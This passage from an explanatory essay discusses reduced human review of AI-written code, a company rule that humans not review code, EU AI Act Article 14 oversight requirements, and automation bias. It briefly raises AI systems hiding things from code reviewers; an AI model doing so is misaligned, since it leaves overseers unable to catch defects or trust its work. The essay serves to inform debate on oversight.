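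This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is some evidence that less human checking is enough for ordinary software. But He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could miss defects, breakdowns and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually well equipped. Its AI systems were writing ordinary business software and, as far as anyone knew, weren't trying to hide anything from the reviewers.

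Some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that a person stay responsible for every change, or at least for certain kinds. If people stop reading the code, they depend on tests and on other AI systems, much as Alice does. They may also gradually lose the understanding they need to write good tests.

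European law sets a standard for human oversight that falls between full understanding and a simple check. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the law treats as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Once its requirements take effect, companies must design these systems so that overseers can properly understand what the systems can and can't do, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly, and reject the output or stop the system. In terms of the air conditioner example, overseers need to be able to predict what the system will do, but they don't have to explain how it works inside.

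Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it. An overseer who knows about the bias can still approve a hundred decisions in an afternoon because checking each one properly would take a week.
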